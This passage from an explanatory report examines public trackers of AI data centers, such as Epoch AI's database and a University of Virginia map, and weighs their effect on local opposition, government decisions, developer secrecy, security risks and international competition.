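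No published evidence shows that a public map of data centers decided any of the November votes or led to a cancellation or moratorium. Epoch AI's database is poorly suited to campaigns against data centers because it adds a site only after construction has started, when it is usually too late to block it. The University of Virginia's map is more relevant because it includes local policy and opposition. Campaigners may well have used it without saying so. Researchers could find out by asking the groups behind the 41 measures where they got their information.

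### Whether governments use the trackers

There is no documented case of a government approving, refusing or delaying a data center because of Epoch AI's database or a similar one, though Epoch AI's briefings for officials and its part in a report on Germany's computing strategy are signs of interest.

Governments often have better sources for sites in their own territory. MDEQ can require a report every two weeks on which turbines are off, a record that outsiders could not match with occasional images. To show how important Colossus 2 was, the Justice Department used a sworn statement from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who called Grok one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of supporting national security work.

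Outside evidence is more useful when officials don't look or don't want to publish what they know. The health department in Memphis could have counted the turbines itself, but SELC published the number. Outside estimates should also matter more for foreign sites, because American officials can't order Huawei to report what it has installed at Horinger. They do have spy satellites, but they seldom reveal what the satellites show.

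### Secrecy and security

Exposure could also make developers more secretive. In Southaven, black fabric covers the fence around the turbines, and one resident told Floodlight that she learned of xAI's arrival only when black fences went up across the street. The fabric blocks the view from the road, but a drone still detected 27 turbines.

It is hard to show that tracking caused such secrecy. Memphis officials negotiated in private before anyone photographed the site, and developers have long applied for permits through companies with unfamiliar names. Huawei's new building design could make its data centers harder to recognize, but nothing suggests that Huawei chose it for that reason. The clearest evidence that tracking did cause secrecy is the loss of Chinese websites that earlier reports on supercomputers had cited.

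Withholding paperwork would hinder trackers more than putting up a fence. If American authorities redacted the number and size of generators or the flow of cooling water, trackers would lose one of their few checks on the cooling model. They already lack this check for Chinese sites. Confidentiality agreements between developers and local officials could have a similar effect by keeping a project's plans out of public records until construction is well under way.

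Restrictions on satellite images would also hurt tracking, but less if only one country imposed them. If the US government stopped Vantor and other American companies from selling detailed images of data centers, trackers could still see new buildings in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and could probably buy some detailed images from Airbus, which is also European.

A public map could help someone attack a data center. The location alone adds little, since the chamber of commerce announced the site of Colossus 2 in March 2025. A labeled image of its power equipment would be more useful to an attacker. Because trackers use only open sources, they can argue that a hostile government could easily do the same work. But the map would save a small group of attackers a lot of effort.

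Trackers have withheld some details, as Pilz and colleagues did for Chinese supercomputers. But Epoch AI names American and Chinese sites and publishes images of them, so it evidently thinks the public benefit is worth some risk.

Published comparisons could also encourage countries to race. The estimate that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 might reassure American officials, or it might persuade Chinese officials to build faster. There is no public evidence yet of either effect. The Justice Department argued that shutting down the Southaven turbines would threaten American AI innovation and national security, and politicians would probably make that argument even if nobody published estimates of Chinese data centers.
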